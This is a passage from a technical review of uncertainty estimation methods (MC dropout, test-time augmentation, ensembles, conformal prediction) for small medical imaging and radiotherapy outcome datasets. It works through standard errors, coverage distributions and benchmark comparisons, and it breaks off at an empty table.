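Q₁ estimates the probability that two random patients with the outcome both score higher than one without it. Q₂ estimates the probability that one patient with the outcome scores higher than two without it. For an AUC of 0.72 in 54 patients, the calculation is:

1. Q₁ = 0.72/1.28 = 0.5625, and Q₂ = 1.0368/1.72 = 0.6028.
2. A² is 0.5184, so the two differences in the formula are 0.0441 and 0.0844.
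3. SE² = (0.2016 + 22 × 0.0441 + 30 × 0.0844)/(23 × 31) = 3.70/713 = 0.0052.
4. SE = 0.072.

The table compares a single test group with a pooled one, assuming that 40% of patients pass the cutoff and that their AUC is 10% higher:

| Patients | With and without the outcome | AUC | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54, all | 23 and 31 | 0.72 | 0.072 | 0.58–0.86 |
| 22 retained | 9 and 13 | 0.79 | 0.104 | 0.59–0.99 |
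| 271, all | 114 and 157 | 0.72 | 0.032 | 0.66–0.78 |
| 108 retained | 45 and 63 | 0.79 | 0.046 | 0.70–0.88 |

The formula is approximate in small groups. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* found that it agreed closely with DeLong's method, which uses every individual score. The largest disagreements were in two datasets with eight and sixteen positive cases, and the group of 22 retained patients has about nine positive cases.

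A proper test of the gain compares retained patients with referred ones. These groups do not overlap, so the variances of their AUCs can be added. Comparing the intervals for the retained patients and the whole group is not a proper test, because the first group is part of the second. If the AUC were 0.79 for 22 retained patients and 0.67 for 32 referred ones, the difference of 0.12 would have a standard error of 0.14 and could easily be due to chance. With all 271 patients, the standard error would be 0.06, and the same difference would be borderline statistically significant.

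The estimates of sensitivity and specificity are no more precise. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* gives the standard error of either proportion, P, in n patients as √(P(1 − P)/n).

By that paper's formula, the standard error is 13 percentage points for a sensitivity of 80% among nine patients with the outcome, and 14 points for a specificity of 60% among 13 patients without it. Classifying one of those nine patients differently changes the sensitivity by 11 points. If the test group had 54 patients, the finding that voting preserved specificity could depend on one or two of them.

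Dohopolski and colleagues examined six rules over a wide range of cutoffs, with five performance measures each, and this many comparisons makes chance findings more likely. If a useless score picked 22 of 54 patients at random, with the usual share of outcomes, their AUC would still exceed the whole group's by 10% or more about one time in five. With four unrelated useless scores, at least one would show a gain that large about 60% of the time, even at a single cutoff. A smooth upward trend across cutoffs is only slightly more reassuring, because each stricter cutoff retains a subset of the same patients, so a group that looks good by chance at one cutoff will usually look good at the next.

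### What would softmax confidence have achieved?

The comparison left out the original network's softmax confidence, which would have required no extra computation. It also left out deep ensembles, as Dohopolski and colleagues acknowledge. Bernhardt and colleagues included both methods in their benchmark of medical image classifiers the same year.

A simple model shows roughly what to expect from softmax confidence. Suppose the network's raw scores follow two normal curves of equal width, one for patients with the outcome and one for those without, far enough apart to give an AUC of 0.72. If a clinic keeps only the 40% of patients whose scores are farthest from the midpoint between the curves, the AUC among them rises to about 0.80. This relative gain of more than 10% requires only one ordinary pass and no uncertainty method. It occurs because the clinic has removed the patients with middling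 scores, whom the network separates worst.

In the study, evidential learning reached a 10% gain with about 40% of patients retained, and TTA and both voting rules reached it with 30–35%. This calculation does not prove that softmax confidence would have matched them, because the network's real scores may not follow normal curves. But it does mean that softmax confidence, which needs no extra computation, could plausibly produce gains as large as those reported, and the study gives no evidence that 300 passes improved on it.

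An ensemble might have needed little extra work. If the five folds all came from the 217 training and validation patients, cross-validation had already produced five networks, and averaging their predictions for the 54 test patients would have given an ensemble. If each fold served in turn as the test group, this would not have worked, because every patient would have been in the training data of some of the networks.

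### Later work on rejecting uncertain predictions

The group tested a similar agreement rule with less closely related signals. In *Towards reliable head and neck cancers locoregional recurrence prediction using delta-radiomics* (2023), Wang, Dohopolski and colleagues predicted whether cancer would return in or near its original site in 224 patients. They used radiomics, numerical features that software calculates from a scan, such as a tumour's shape and texture. They included changes in these features between PET/CT scans taken before and after radiotherapy. They combined separate models for the clinical, PET and CT data. The preprint appeared in August 2022, before the four-way comparison, which cites it.

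The system estimated aleatoric uncertainty with TTA and epistemic uncertainty with an autoencoder-style anomaly detector. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its training data, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unusual patient. The system rejected a prediction if either uncertainty exceeded its cutoff, which is the strict voting rule with two signals. An anomaly detector does not depend on the predicted probability, so these two signals should overlap less than the dropout and TTA signals from one network would.

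Most performance measures improved as the share of rejected patients rose from zero to about 25%. At that point, using both signals gave slightly better results than either alone, but the difference was not statistically significant, so even with more varied signals, a few hundred patients were not enough to show that agreement helps. The improvement over rejecting nobody became significant only when the system rejected more than half of the patients.

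In *Enhancing prediction of primary site recurrence in head and neck cancer*, Hu, Taing and colleagues (2025) used TTA and conformal prediction again, with 249 patients, 57 of whom had a recurrence. They used radiomic and clinical features and pooled the test results from five folds. For each fold, they chose a probability cutoff between 0.2 and 0.5 using the validation patients. They also shifted the entropy so that it peaked at this cutoff instead of at 0.5.

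For test-time augmentation, Hu and colleagues added random noise to the features five times. When they excluded the roughly 30% of patients with the highest entropy, sensitivity rose from 0.526 to 0.629. But this only brought sensitivity back into the range that the ordinary models had reached with nobody excluded, which was 0.586 to 0.632 across five repeated runs of the main analysis. Hu and colleagues do not explain why sensitivity started at only 0.526.

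For conformal prediction, they aimed for 95% coverage and called a prediction certain if its set contained exactly one label:

| | 112 certain patients | 137 uncertain patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a recurrence | 17 (15%) | 40 (29%) |
| Recurrences the model predicted | 9 of 17 (53%) | 21 of 40 (53%) |
| Patients without a recurrence whom it cleared | 93 of 95 (98%) | 86 of 97 (89%) |
| Correct predictions | 102 of 112 (91%) | 107 of 137 (78%) |
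| AUC | 0.899 | 0.787 |

The model's 91% accuracy in the certain group was only six percentage points higher than predicting "no recurrence" for every patient. It missed eight of the 17 recurrences in that group, and a doctor who relaxed follow-up for patients with a certain negative prediction would have missed them too. The AUC difference of 0.112 has a standard error of about 0.07 by the Hanley and McNeil formula, so chance could explain it even in this larger pooled comparison.

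## How does a small dataset affect each reliability signal?

The feeding tube study had too few patients to rank its methods. *An evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods and measures* (MacRae, van der Hoek et al., 2026) tested three methods on larger groups of head and neck cancer patients, all treated at one hospital in Groningen. It then retrained the models on fewer patients to measure how the uncertainty changed.

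### Four outcome models from Groningen

Two of the four models predict side effects six months after radiotherapy: dysphagia (difficulty swallowing), which 22% of patients had, and xerostomia (dry mouth), which 42% had. Their cohort had 1,205 patients, 241 of them in the test group. The other two models predict two-year survival and two-year locoregional control, meaning the cancer hasn't returned in or near its original site. Their cohort had only 340 patients, 85 of them in the test group, and about a quarter had each unfavourable outcome. All four models combine 3D images with clinical features.

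MC dropout used 50 passes, with a dropout rate of 0.2 for the side effects and 0.1 for the other outcomes. TTA used 50 versions of each case, and each deep ensemble had ten networks. The average probability served as the prediction. MacRae and colleagues left out conformal prediction because doctors use the predicted risk itself, not a set of labels, to choose a treatment. The AUCs on the test patients were:

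| Outcome | Ordinary network | MC dropout | Deep ensemble | TTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dysphagia | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Xerostomia | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Two-year survival | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Locoregional control | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The only statistically significant change was the fall from 0.88 to 0.80 with test-time augmentation on dysphagia. Medeiros saw similar losses in models trained without augmentation, but the Groningen models had been trained with the same random alterations. MacRae and colleagues attribute the fall to the mixture of inputs, because noise that suits a CT scan is less realistic in a dose map and meaningless for clinical features. The apparent gains on locoregional control could easily be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the ordinary network runs from 0.42 to 0.73.

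With dropout and ensembles, more certain predictions were more often correct for all four outcomes, and ensembles showed the closest match between certainty and accuracy. Test-time augmentation gave mixed results on the two side effects. The comparison is coarse for survival and locoregional control because the 85 test patients could fill only three bins with the required minimum of 25 patients each.

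Removing the most uncertain half of the patients raised the accuracy for dysphagia from 0.8 to over 0.9 with both dropout and ensembles. However, predicting "no dysphagia" for everyone would already be right for 78% of patients. Suppose, as before, that the raw scores follow two normal curves of equal width, now with an AUC of 0.88 and an outcome rate of 22%. Keeping the half with the highest softmax confidence then raises accuracy from 85% to 96%, but the retained patients are mostly easy negatives, and only about 8% have dysphagia. MacRae and colleagues compared the three methods with one another but not with the entropy of one ordinary pass, which might have produced about the same gain.

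### Why was mutual information the least stable measure?

Entropy and variance tracked accuracy most consistently. Mutual information was erratic with several methods, and for xerostomia with dropout it did not rise as accuracy fell. MacRae and colleagues consider it unsuitable for outcome models because it is the difference between two entropies, so random variation between passes affects it strongly.

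That is probably not the whole explanation, because both entropies come from the same passes and much of their sampling error cancels. If the passes for a patient with average risk p differ only a little, then

mutual information ≈ variance / (2p(1 − p))

so the two measures have similar relative sampling errors. They differ more in how strongly they depend on p. If dropout shifts the network's raw output by a typical amount σ, the predicted risk shifts by about σp(1 − p), which gives

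variance ≈ σ² [p(1 − p)]²

mutual information ≈ σ² p(1 − p) / 2

Between a patient with a 50% risk and one with a 10% risk, the variance falls by a factor of almost eight and the mutual information by a factor of less than three. Ranking patients by variance therefore gives an order closer to that of softmax confidence, while the ranking by mutual information depends more on differences in σ. If σ predicts errors poorly in these models and the average risk predicts them well, mutual information should perform worst, as it did.

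### Does uncertainty fall as patients are added?

To test the effect of dataset size, MacRae and colleagues first trained the side effect models on 100 patients and the other two on 50. They then added patients in steps of the same size, retraining after each step, until too few remained for another. They repeated the whole sequence ten times, using the same test patients throughout.

The AUC rose as the training group grew, so the models were learning. But entropy stayed level or rose slightly for all four outcomes, and variance and mutual information fell only in the ensembles for xerostomia.

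It is easier to see why the entropy didn't fall. For a patient with an average predicted risk of 30% and a standard deviation of 0.10 between passes, the entropy is 0.611 and the mutual information is about 0.024. Even if more data removed all disagreement between the passes, the entropy would drop by only 4%. The aleatoric part can also grow. A network trained on 50 patients can fit them almost perfectly and then predict a 95% risk for a new patient whose true risk is 70%, with an entropy of 0.199. If more training data lower the prediction to 75%, the entropy rises to 0.562 even though the prediction is closer to the true risk.

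MacRae and colleagues suggest the same cause, that small training sets lead the models to underestimate aleatoric uncertainty. Experiments on other data in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) support this explanation. When networks were trained on 1% to 100% of several datasets, the estimated aleatoric uncertainty consistently rose with the amount of data. It should have stayed level, because the images were no noisier. MacRae and colleagues also mention that newer patients make a cohort more varied as treatments change. This matters for a hospital that keeps collecting data, but it can hardly explain their result, because they drew the extra patients from one fixed cohort.

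Variance and mutual information rarely fell, which is more worrying because they are supposed to measure what the model has not yet learned. Osband and colleagues' objection offers one reason for this when the dropout rate is fixed. *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (2020) analyses a very simple network and finds that the variance depends on the dropout rate, the size of the network and the size of the predicted value, but not on the number of training cases.

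Disagreement between the networks in an ensemble can come from random differences between training runs and from the limited sample of training cases. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) estimated the two effects separately and found that training randomness contributed more. In ordinary ensembles, whose networks all train on the same cases, disagreement had a correlation of about 0.95 with the part due to training randomness. Adding patients directly reduces the part due to the limited sample, so an ordinary ensemble's disagreement may change little.

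With very few training cases, disagreement can even fall as the training set shrinks. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, trained ensembles of ten residual networks on subsets of CIFAR-10. Above about 1,000 training images, mutual information fell as the training set grew, as it should, and was higher for wrong predictions than for correct ones. Below 1,000 images, it rose with more data and was about the same for wrong and correct predictions. They saw a similar dip when they trained large but simpler networks on little data, using either dropout or ensembles. In those cases, mutual information was lower for house numbers than for the kinds of images the network had trained on, so it was worse than chance at detecting unfamiliar images.

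The threshold of 1,000 images comes from a ten-class task and doesn't carry over directly to a clinical model with two outcomes. But the Groningen training groups were all smaller than that, as are most datasets in radiotherapy. A low average uncertainty in a model trained on 50 patients is therefore no evidence that 50 patients were enough. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) reports that a modified ensemble restores the expected fall in uncertainty without reducing performance, but so far this has been shown only in simple fully connected networks.

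### Why did chest radiographs give a different answer?

Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, found the pattern that MacRae and colleagues did not. They fine-tuned DINOv2, a pretrained image network, to detect eight findings on chest radiographs, using ten training sets that ranged from about 138 to 137,593 images. Every five epochs, they ran 30 passes with a dropout rate of 0.1 on 34,860 validation images and averaged the standard deviation.

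More training data lowered the standard deviation at every stage of training. Within each run, the standard deviation followed the validation loss, falling for the first 20 to 30 epochs and then rising as the network overfitted. All eight findings showed the same pattern. The rise is useful to developers because the standard deviation, unlike the validation loss, can be computed without labels.

Several differences between the two studies could explain the conflict:

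- The radiograph training sets differed in size by a factor of 1,000. The side effect models can have had at most about nine times as many patients in the largest training group as in the smallest, and the other two at most five times.
- Hauke and colleagues measured the standard deviation, which is less affected by aleatoric uncertainty than entropy is. This can't be the only reason, since the variance under dropout didn't fall in Groningen either.
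- A radiograph shows fluid around the lung directly. Whether a patient can swallow normally six months after treatment, or is alive after two years, depends partly on events that no scan has recorded.
- The radiograph network was pretrained, and de Jong and colleagues found that fine-tuned networks behave differently from those trained from scratch.

A fifth difference, the amount of training, weakens the radiograph result itself. Every run lasted 150 epochs with batches of 48 images, so the smallest training set allowed about 450 weight updates and the largest about 430,000. Networks compared at the same epoch therefore differed in both training set size and number of updates. A barely trained network predicts probabilities near 0.5, where a given shift in the raw output changes the probability most, and this alone produces a large standard deviation. De Jong and colleagues avoided the problem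 by training for more epochs on smaller sets. However, Hauke and colleagues saw clear overfitting at every size, which suggests that even the networks with the smallest training sets were not simply undertrained.

The radiograph study also tested whether dropout detects errors better than a single ordinary pass alone, a comparison most clinical studies omit. Ranking predictions by their distance from 0.5 in one ordinary pass detected errors with an AUC of 0.74. Adding the dropout standard deviation raised this to 0.77, a small gain of 0.023 before rounding (95% interval 0.014 to 0.033). A study with 54 test patients could not have detected this gain, because its AUC would have a standard error of about 0.07.

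The average level of uncertainty is also separate from how the scores rank patients. In Groningen, uncertainty matched accuracy about equally well at all training sizes. A small team can therefore still use the scores to decide which patients to check first, but their average is a poor guide to whether the team has collected enough data.

### How far can coverage fall below its target?

For conformal prediction, the question is how many patients are available for calibration. The usual guarantee holds for any number, but only as an average over possible calibration sets, and a hospital uses the threshold from one set for every later patient. The coverage it actually gets follows a known distribution, which Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, derive as follows:

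1. Let F(s) be the share of future patients whose true label has a score of s or less. If the threshold is s, the coverage is F(s).
2. Apply F to each of the n calibration scores. If no scores are tied, this gives n independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, however good or bad the network is.
3. The threshold is the score at position k, which is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The coverage C is therefore the k-th smallest of the n random numbers.
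4. C is at most c exactly when at least k of the n numbers are at most c.

The last step is a question about coin tosses with probability c, and the answer is

P(C ≤ c) = Σ [n! / (j!(n − j)!)] cʲ (1 − c)ⁿ⁻ʲ, with the sum over j from k to n.

This is the Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. Its average is k/(n + 1). When k needs no rounding, its variance is α(1 − α)/(n + 2), as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states. For a target of 90%, the distribution gives:

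| Calibration cases | Average coverage | Standard deviation | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.083 | 19.7% |
| 50 | 0.902 | 0.041 | 11.2% |
| 100 | 0.901 | 0.030 | 5.5% |
| 200 | 0.900 | 0.021 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.900 | 0.009 | Below 0.1% |

The top row agrees with the 19% that Kladny and colleagues measured on images of colon tissue. In their experiment, such shortfalls disappeared only with 200 calibration cases. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration cases, which keeps coverage between roughly 0.88 and 0.92.

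A small test group makes a shortfall in coverage hard to notice. With 50 calibration patients and 50 test patients, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 0.06, and each group contributes roughly half of the variance. A developer who did everything correctly could easily measure 84%.

Informative sets require at least 1/α − 1 calibration cases because the position k can't be greater than n. The minimum is 9 cases for a target of 90% and 19 for 95%. If the developer calibrates each class separately, the minimum applies to each class. With a dysphagia rate of 22%, a calibration set would need about 86 patients to include an expected 19 with dysphagia. Even with 19, the coverage for those patients would have a 13.5% chance of being below 90% when the target is 95%.

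In *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift*, Akhtar and Tanveer (2026) tested an existing conformal method without separate class thresholds on skin images from a new source. It covered 96.4% of the cases it accepted, but only 77.0% of accepted cases with actinic keratosis, a precancerous condition. Their method uses validation cases to find poorly covered classes and gives each a separate threshold, which raised coverage for actinic keratosis to 97.0%. It does the same for classes with too few validation cases to judge. If a class selected for a separate threshold has too few calibration cases to set one, the method includes that class in every prediction set.

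### The price of a firmer guarantee

Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues replace the average guarantee with one about the single threshold that a team will use. The team chooses a minimum coverage and the confidence with which it wants to reach it, such as 90% coverage with 95% confidence. The Beta distribution then gives the lowest position k at which

P(C ≥ minimum coverage) ≥ chosen confidence

With 100 calibration cases and a target of 90% coverage, the ordinary conformal method uses the 91st-lowest score as its threshold. By one estimate, about 46% of these thresholds give coverage below 90%, and about 10% give coverage below 86%. The corrected method uses the 96th-lowest score, so coverage falls below 90% in fewer than 5% of calibrations. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) develops a related correction for two-class models.

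Ensuring at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence requires larger prediction sets, and the increase is greater when the calibration set is smaller. With 50 cases, the threshold moves from the 46th to the 49th lowest calibration score, and average coverage rises from 90% to 96%. In the model with two normal curves, an AUC of 0.72 and equally common outcomes, the share of patients who get a single label then falls from about 42% to 21%. With 1,000 cases, average coverage only has to rise to about 92%. With fewer than 29 cases, no score meets the requirement, because even the highest gives less than 90% coverage more than 5% of the time.

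Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues suggest accepting a lower minimum coverage or a lower confidence if the prediction sets become too large to be useful. The clinic then at least makes an explicit choice. With the ordinary method, any shortfall in coverage is left to chance and goes unreported.

### Can the same few cases adapt and calibrate a pretrained model?

Pretrained models seem to offer a way around small datasets. A vision-language model learns from large collections of images paired with text, and can classify a new image by comparing it with a written description of each class. Its accuracy on a medical task is often modest, so developers usually adapt it with a few labelled images per class, for example by fitting a new last layer. The same images are then the obvious choice for the calibration set.

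Using the same patients to train the new layer and calibrate the conformal threshold breaks exchangeability. The layer fits these patients' images better than later ones, so the threshold is too low and coverage falls below the target.

Silva-Rodríguez, Fillioux and colleagues (2025), in *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models*, solve this with a cheaper form of full conformal prediction, which keeps the pretrained network fixed and refits only the last layer. For each new image, the procedure is:

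1. Assume one of the possible labels for the new image and add it to the few labelled ones.
2. Fit the last layer to all of them together.
3. Compute the nonconformity score of every image, including the new one.
4. Put the assumed label in the set if the new image's score is no higher than the threshold from the labelled images.
5. Repeat with each of the other labels.

If the assumed label is correct and the fit does not depend on the order of the images, the new image has the same influence on the layer as each labelled image. Their scores are therefore exchangeable, and the usual coverage guarantee holds.

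The drawback is one fit per label for every new image. To make this affordable, they replace the usual gradual training with a formula. For class c, the weights are

w(c) = t(c) + Σ v(i), with the sum over the images i labelled c,

where t(c) is the network's representation of the written description and v(i) is its representation of an image. On a skin dataset with 16 classes, this took about 30 milliseconds per image, compared with at least 2.8 seconds for ordinary training of the layer. A model with two outcomes would need only two fits per patient.

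The method was tested on nine datasets of tissue slides, retinal photographs and chest radiographs, with 16 labelled images per class. Adaptation raised average accuracy by 16.9 percentage points. The full conformal sets were nearly 27% smaller than those from split conformal prediction with the unadapted model, and had similar coverage. Ordinary adaptation and calibration on the same images also gave smaller sets, but their coverage was too low.

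The method is attractive for a small hospital because no labelled patient has to be kept out of training. But coverage on individual datasets often missed its target, even for split conformal prediction without adaptation. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues point to differences between patients and to the use of equal numbers per class when real patients are not evenly divided. The guarantee is also still an average over possible sets of labelled images, so coverage can be poor for an unlucky set. All nine tasks involved diseases or tissues visible in the image, so it is unclear whether a pretrained model's features would be as useful for predicting relapse or side effects.

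A second method, from *Trustworthy Few-Shot Transfer of Medical VLMs through Split Conformal Prediction* (Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz, 2025), avoids the repeated fits by adapting the last layer to the calibration and test images together, without matching any image to its label. It uses the calibration labels only to estimate how common each class is. Both groups of images influence the layer in the same way, and the labels can still be used for calibration. At a 90% target, coverage was 89.8%, and the average prediction set shrank from 4.00 to 3.30 labels.

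Accuracy rose by only 5.1 points, far less than with labelled adaptation. Sharing the images doesn't maintain coverage by itself. An earlier method that also adapts to unlabelled test images produced sets averaging only 2.16 labels, but its coverage fell to 72.6%. Comparing the methods by set size alone would be misleading, because the method with the smallest sets missed the diagnosis most often.

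### Cutoffs from a few dozen patients

A clinic needs a cutoff before it can act on scores from dropout, TTA or deterministic methods. Hauke and colleagues gave their network's results to an AI agent that either accepted each finding or ordered another check, and found that the form of the uncertainty signal affected its decisions. Among findings with above-median uncertainty, the agent accepted a wrong reading in 8.5% of cases when it received the raw numbers, and in 2.7% when it received a simple flag for a high risk of error. They had 34,860 validation images for setting the flag's cutoff, while a radiotherapy team may have 50 patients.

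A cutoff at a percentile of the validation patients' scores is the k-th smallest of n scores, like a conformal threshold, so the share of future patients below it follows the same Beta distribution. If a team uses the 40th percentile of 54 patients, k is 22, and the share of later patients retained has a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. The clinic could report anywhere from about 27% to 53% of its predictions, even if its patients haven't changed. To be 95% sure of staying within five points of 40%, the team would need about 370 validation patients.

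The accuracy of the retained predictions is even harder to estimate. MacRae and colleagues suggest looking for the cutoff at which validation accuracy reaches a desired level, such as 90% to 95%. If a cutoff retained 42 of 85 patients and four of those 42 predictions were wrong, it would appear to meet the 90% target, but the 95% interval for the true error rate would run from about 3% to 23%.

Searching for the cutoff makes the accuracy estimate less reliable, because the search favours lucky results. Suppose a model is right for 80% of patients and its uncertainty score is useless. Accuracy among 20 retained patients will still be at least 90% about one time in five. A team that tries ten cutoffs has more chances to find such a group, and the accuracy will probably drop back towards 80% in the clinic. The selective classification procedure of Angelopoulos and Bates accounts for this uncertainty,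 but with so few patients it will often find no cutoff whose accuracy it can guarantee.

Rescaling the scores can add further instability. To compare their measures, MacRae and colleagues rescaled variance and mutual information so that the lowest value among the test patients became 0 and the highest became 1. They warn against using this in a clinic. If the highest variance in a group is 0.02 and the next patient has 0.04, the rescaled values of all earlier patients fall by about half, and many who were above a cutoff of 0.5 will fall below it and pass. A cutoff on the original scale avoids this.

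A team can measure how unstable its cutoff is without collecting more data. It draws 1,000 random samples from its validation patients, with replacement, each the same size as the original group, and repeats the whole search for a cutoff in each sample. If a patient's prediction passes the cutoff in 600 samples and fails in 400, the decision to report it depends largely on who happened to be in the validation group.

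## Do larger imaging benchmarks rank the methods the same way?

The Groningen models were tested on at most 241 patients, too few to distinguish methods whose results differ by a few hundredths. Several teams have compared the same methods on public collections of medical images, which are often far larger. The teams' rankings differ, often for reasons that have little to do with the methods themselves, such as which layers contain dropout.

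In 2022, Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine confidence scores on six datasets. The images ranged from 28-by-28-pixel pictures of colon tissue to 512-by-512-pixel retinal photographs, and the retinal test set contained 42,670 photographs. They trained all the networks with dropout at a rate of 0.1 after each layer of weights, so MC dropout and softmax confidence used the same weights and differed only at test time. Some earlier studies took softmax confidence from a network trained without dropout, so their comparisons with MC dropout mixed the effect of the training with that of the score.

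No score consistently beat softmax confidence, and two other network designs gave the same result. MC dropout used ten passes, and more passes brought no notable improvement. Ensembles of three networks were more accurate than single networks on all six datasets but did not consistently rank errors better. DUQ sometimes failed to learn the task; on breast ultrasound, its accuracy was 56%, compared with 74% for the ordinary network. The benchmark did not include TTA, conformal prediction or evidential learning.

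### Retinal photographs of three diseases

In November 2026, Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues published *Beyond Accuracy*, a comparison using more than 242,000 retinal photographs from 32 datasets. The tasks, each with two classes, were to detect diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage from diabetes), age-related macular degeneration (which destroys central vision) and glaucoma (which damages the optic nerve).

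Most of the photographs were used for training and validation. According to the list of datasets, at most 851 glaucoma photographs were available for testing, and a fifth of the test pool was used for conformal calibration. The glaucoma results therefore come from fewer than 700 photographs, and the diabetic retinopathy results from fewer than 5,000.

The benchmark had three model configurations. One used DINOv2, which had learned its features from everyday photographs, and another used RETFound-Green, which had learned them from retinal photographs. The third combined DINOv2 with focal loss, a training loss that gives difficult images more weight and is meant to improve calibration. In all three, the feature layers stayed frozen and only a final linear layer learned the task. MC dropout used 50 passes, TTA used 20 altered versions of each photograph, and the ensemble had five final layers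 on the same features. For these three methods, the main uncertainty score was the standard deviation of the predicted probabilities. The table gives the AURC, the area under the curve of risk against retained fraction, where lower is better:

| Disease and model | Softmax confidence | MC dropout | TTA | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macular degeneration, DINOv2 | 0.126 | 0.128 | 0.052 | 0.154 |
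| Macular degeneration, RETFound-Green | 0.162 | 0.152 | 0.072 | 0.181 |
| Macular degeneration, focal loss | 0.122 | 0.168 | 0.132 | 0.165 |
| Glaucoma, DINOv2 | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0.042 | 0.106 |
| Glaucoma, RETFound-Green | 0.055 | 0.056 | 0.053 | 0.071 |
| Glaucoma, focal loss | 0.072 | 0.120 | 0.116 | 0.171 |
| Diabetic retinopathy, DINOv2 | 0.167 | 0.178 | 0.184 | 0.190 |
| Diabetic retinopathy, RETFound-Green | 0.153 | 0.166 | 0.236 | 0.194 |
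| Diabetic retinopathy, focal loss | 0.163 | 0.250 | 0.267 | 0.269 |

TTA beat softmax confidence in four of the nine rows, MC dropout did so in one, and the ensemble's standard deviation did so in none. Some of TTA's gains were large. For glaucoma with DINOv2, a clinic that accepted a 5% error rate could have reported 61% of predictions with TTA, compared with 44% with softmax confidence. For diabetic retinopathy, the clinic could have reported no more than 6% of predictions at that error rate with any method.

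With RETFound-Green, TTA also lowered the diagnostic AUC for macular degeneration from 0.883 to 0.810 (95% interval for the change, −0.107 to −0.040). This may be partly because the model's frozen layers could not adapt to altered photographs during training. Yet in the same setting, TTA improved the AURC from 0.162 to 0.072.

### Did TTA rank errors better, or make fewer of them?

The rarity of the diseases probably explains much of this pattern. According to the dataset list, about 4% of the macular degeneration photographs and 6% of the glaucoma photographs show the disease, compared with 29% for diabetic retinopathy. Jebeli and colleagues weighted the classes by inverse frequency during training, so one photograph with macular degeneration counted as much as about 25 without it. As in the feeding tube study, such weighting distorts the predicted risks. A weight of w turns a true risk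 r into

p = wr/(wr + 1 − r)

With w = 25, a photograph with a true risk of 10% gets a predicted probability of 74%. The network flags it as diseased at a cutoff of 50%, and nine out of ten flags at this risk level are false alarms. The calibration errors fit this explanation. With DINOv2, the ECE was 0.257 for macular degeneration and 0.171 for glaucoma, but only 0.045 for diabetic retinopathy.

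TTA seems to have corrected some of this distortion. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. With TTA, the DINOv2 model's score fell from 0.156 to 0.112 for macular degeneration and from 0.129 to 0.095 for glaucoma, but hardly changed for diabetic retinopathy. With RETFound-Green, the score fell only for macular degeneration, which was also the only disease where that model's AURC improved much.

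Much of TTA's advantage may therefore come from fewer false alarms rather than a better ranking of errors. The AURC cannot separate the two, and *Beyond Accuracy* does not report an error-detection AUC. Fewer false alarms would also explain how RETFound-Green's AURC improved while its diagnostic AUC fell, because the diagnostic AUC does not depend on the cutoff. A developer can reduce false alarms without any extra passes by raising the cutoff or converting the probabilities back to true risks. TTA should have to beat that simpler correction, which the benchmark did not test.

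### What frozen features hide

The benchmark provides little evidence about MC dropout in general. Only the final layer had dropout, at a rate of 0.1, so the spread of predictions across passes could not reflect uncertainty about the image features. Averaging the passes changed the diagnostic AUC by at most 0.002 in any setting.

The ensemble had the same limitation. A single linear layer with the usual loss has essentially one best solution, whatever its starting weights, so the five layers probably differed mainly because each had its own split of the data into training and validation sets. Their poor results are not evidence against ensembles of separately trained networks.

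The formula for the score also mattered. For glaucoma with focal loss, the ensemble's AURC was 0.171 with the standard deviation but 0.081 with predictive entropy, close to the 0.072 of softmax confidence. The standard deviation usually falls as confidence rises because it depends on the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.05 at 0.95. But focal loss discourages extreme probabilities, and between 0.5 and 0.7 the factor falls only to 0.21, so the standard deviation is only weakly related to softmax confidence. That would explain why all three standard deviations did worse than softmax confidence in every row with focal loss.

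Focal loss also made calibration worse, with an ECE of 0.350 for macular degeneration compared with 0.257 for the ordinary loss. Even so, softmax confidence had a slightly lower AURC with focal loss than with the ordinary loss for all three diseases.

### Coverage near its target, with unknown set sizes

At a target of 90%, conformal coverage ranged from 86.0% to 95.2% across all diseases, models and ways of averaging predictions. Both extremes came from glaucoma, which had the smallest calibration set. With at most 170 calibration photographs and 681 test photographs, measured coverage varies by chance with a standard deviation of at least 2.6 percentage points, so neither extreme is surprising.

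Jebeli and colleagues compare these results with "raw" prediction sets, which contained the true label in at most 37% of cases and sometimes never. This comparison overstates the benefit of conformal prediction. With two classes, if every set contained just the more probable label, coverage would equal the model's accuracy, which was far higher than 37%. Most of the raw sets must therefore have been empty, as happens when a label is included only if its probability is at least 90%.

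The benchmark also does not report the size of the conformal sets, so a clinic cannot tell how many patients would have received a single label. The calibration and test photographs came from the same pool, so the results do not show how well coverage would hold at a new hospital.

### Segmentation with equal and unequal numbers of passes

The October 2026 study by Maganti and Gowda trained complete segmentation networks, which avoided the problem of frozen features. In its 24 comparisons with equal numbers of passes, TTA's error-detection AUC exceeded dropout's by 0.047 to 0.065 on skin lesions and bowel polyps, but by only 0.004 to 0.019 on retinal vessels.

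More passes closed part of the gap. The table gives the error-detection AUC when variance is the uncertainty score:

| Dataset | Training images | Dropout, 6 passes | Dropout, 50 passes | TTA, 6 versions | Ensemble of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
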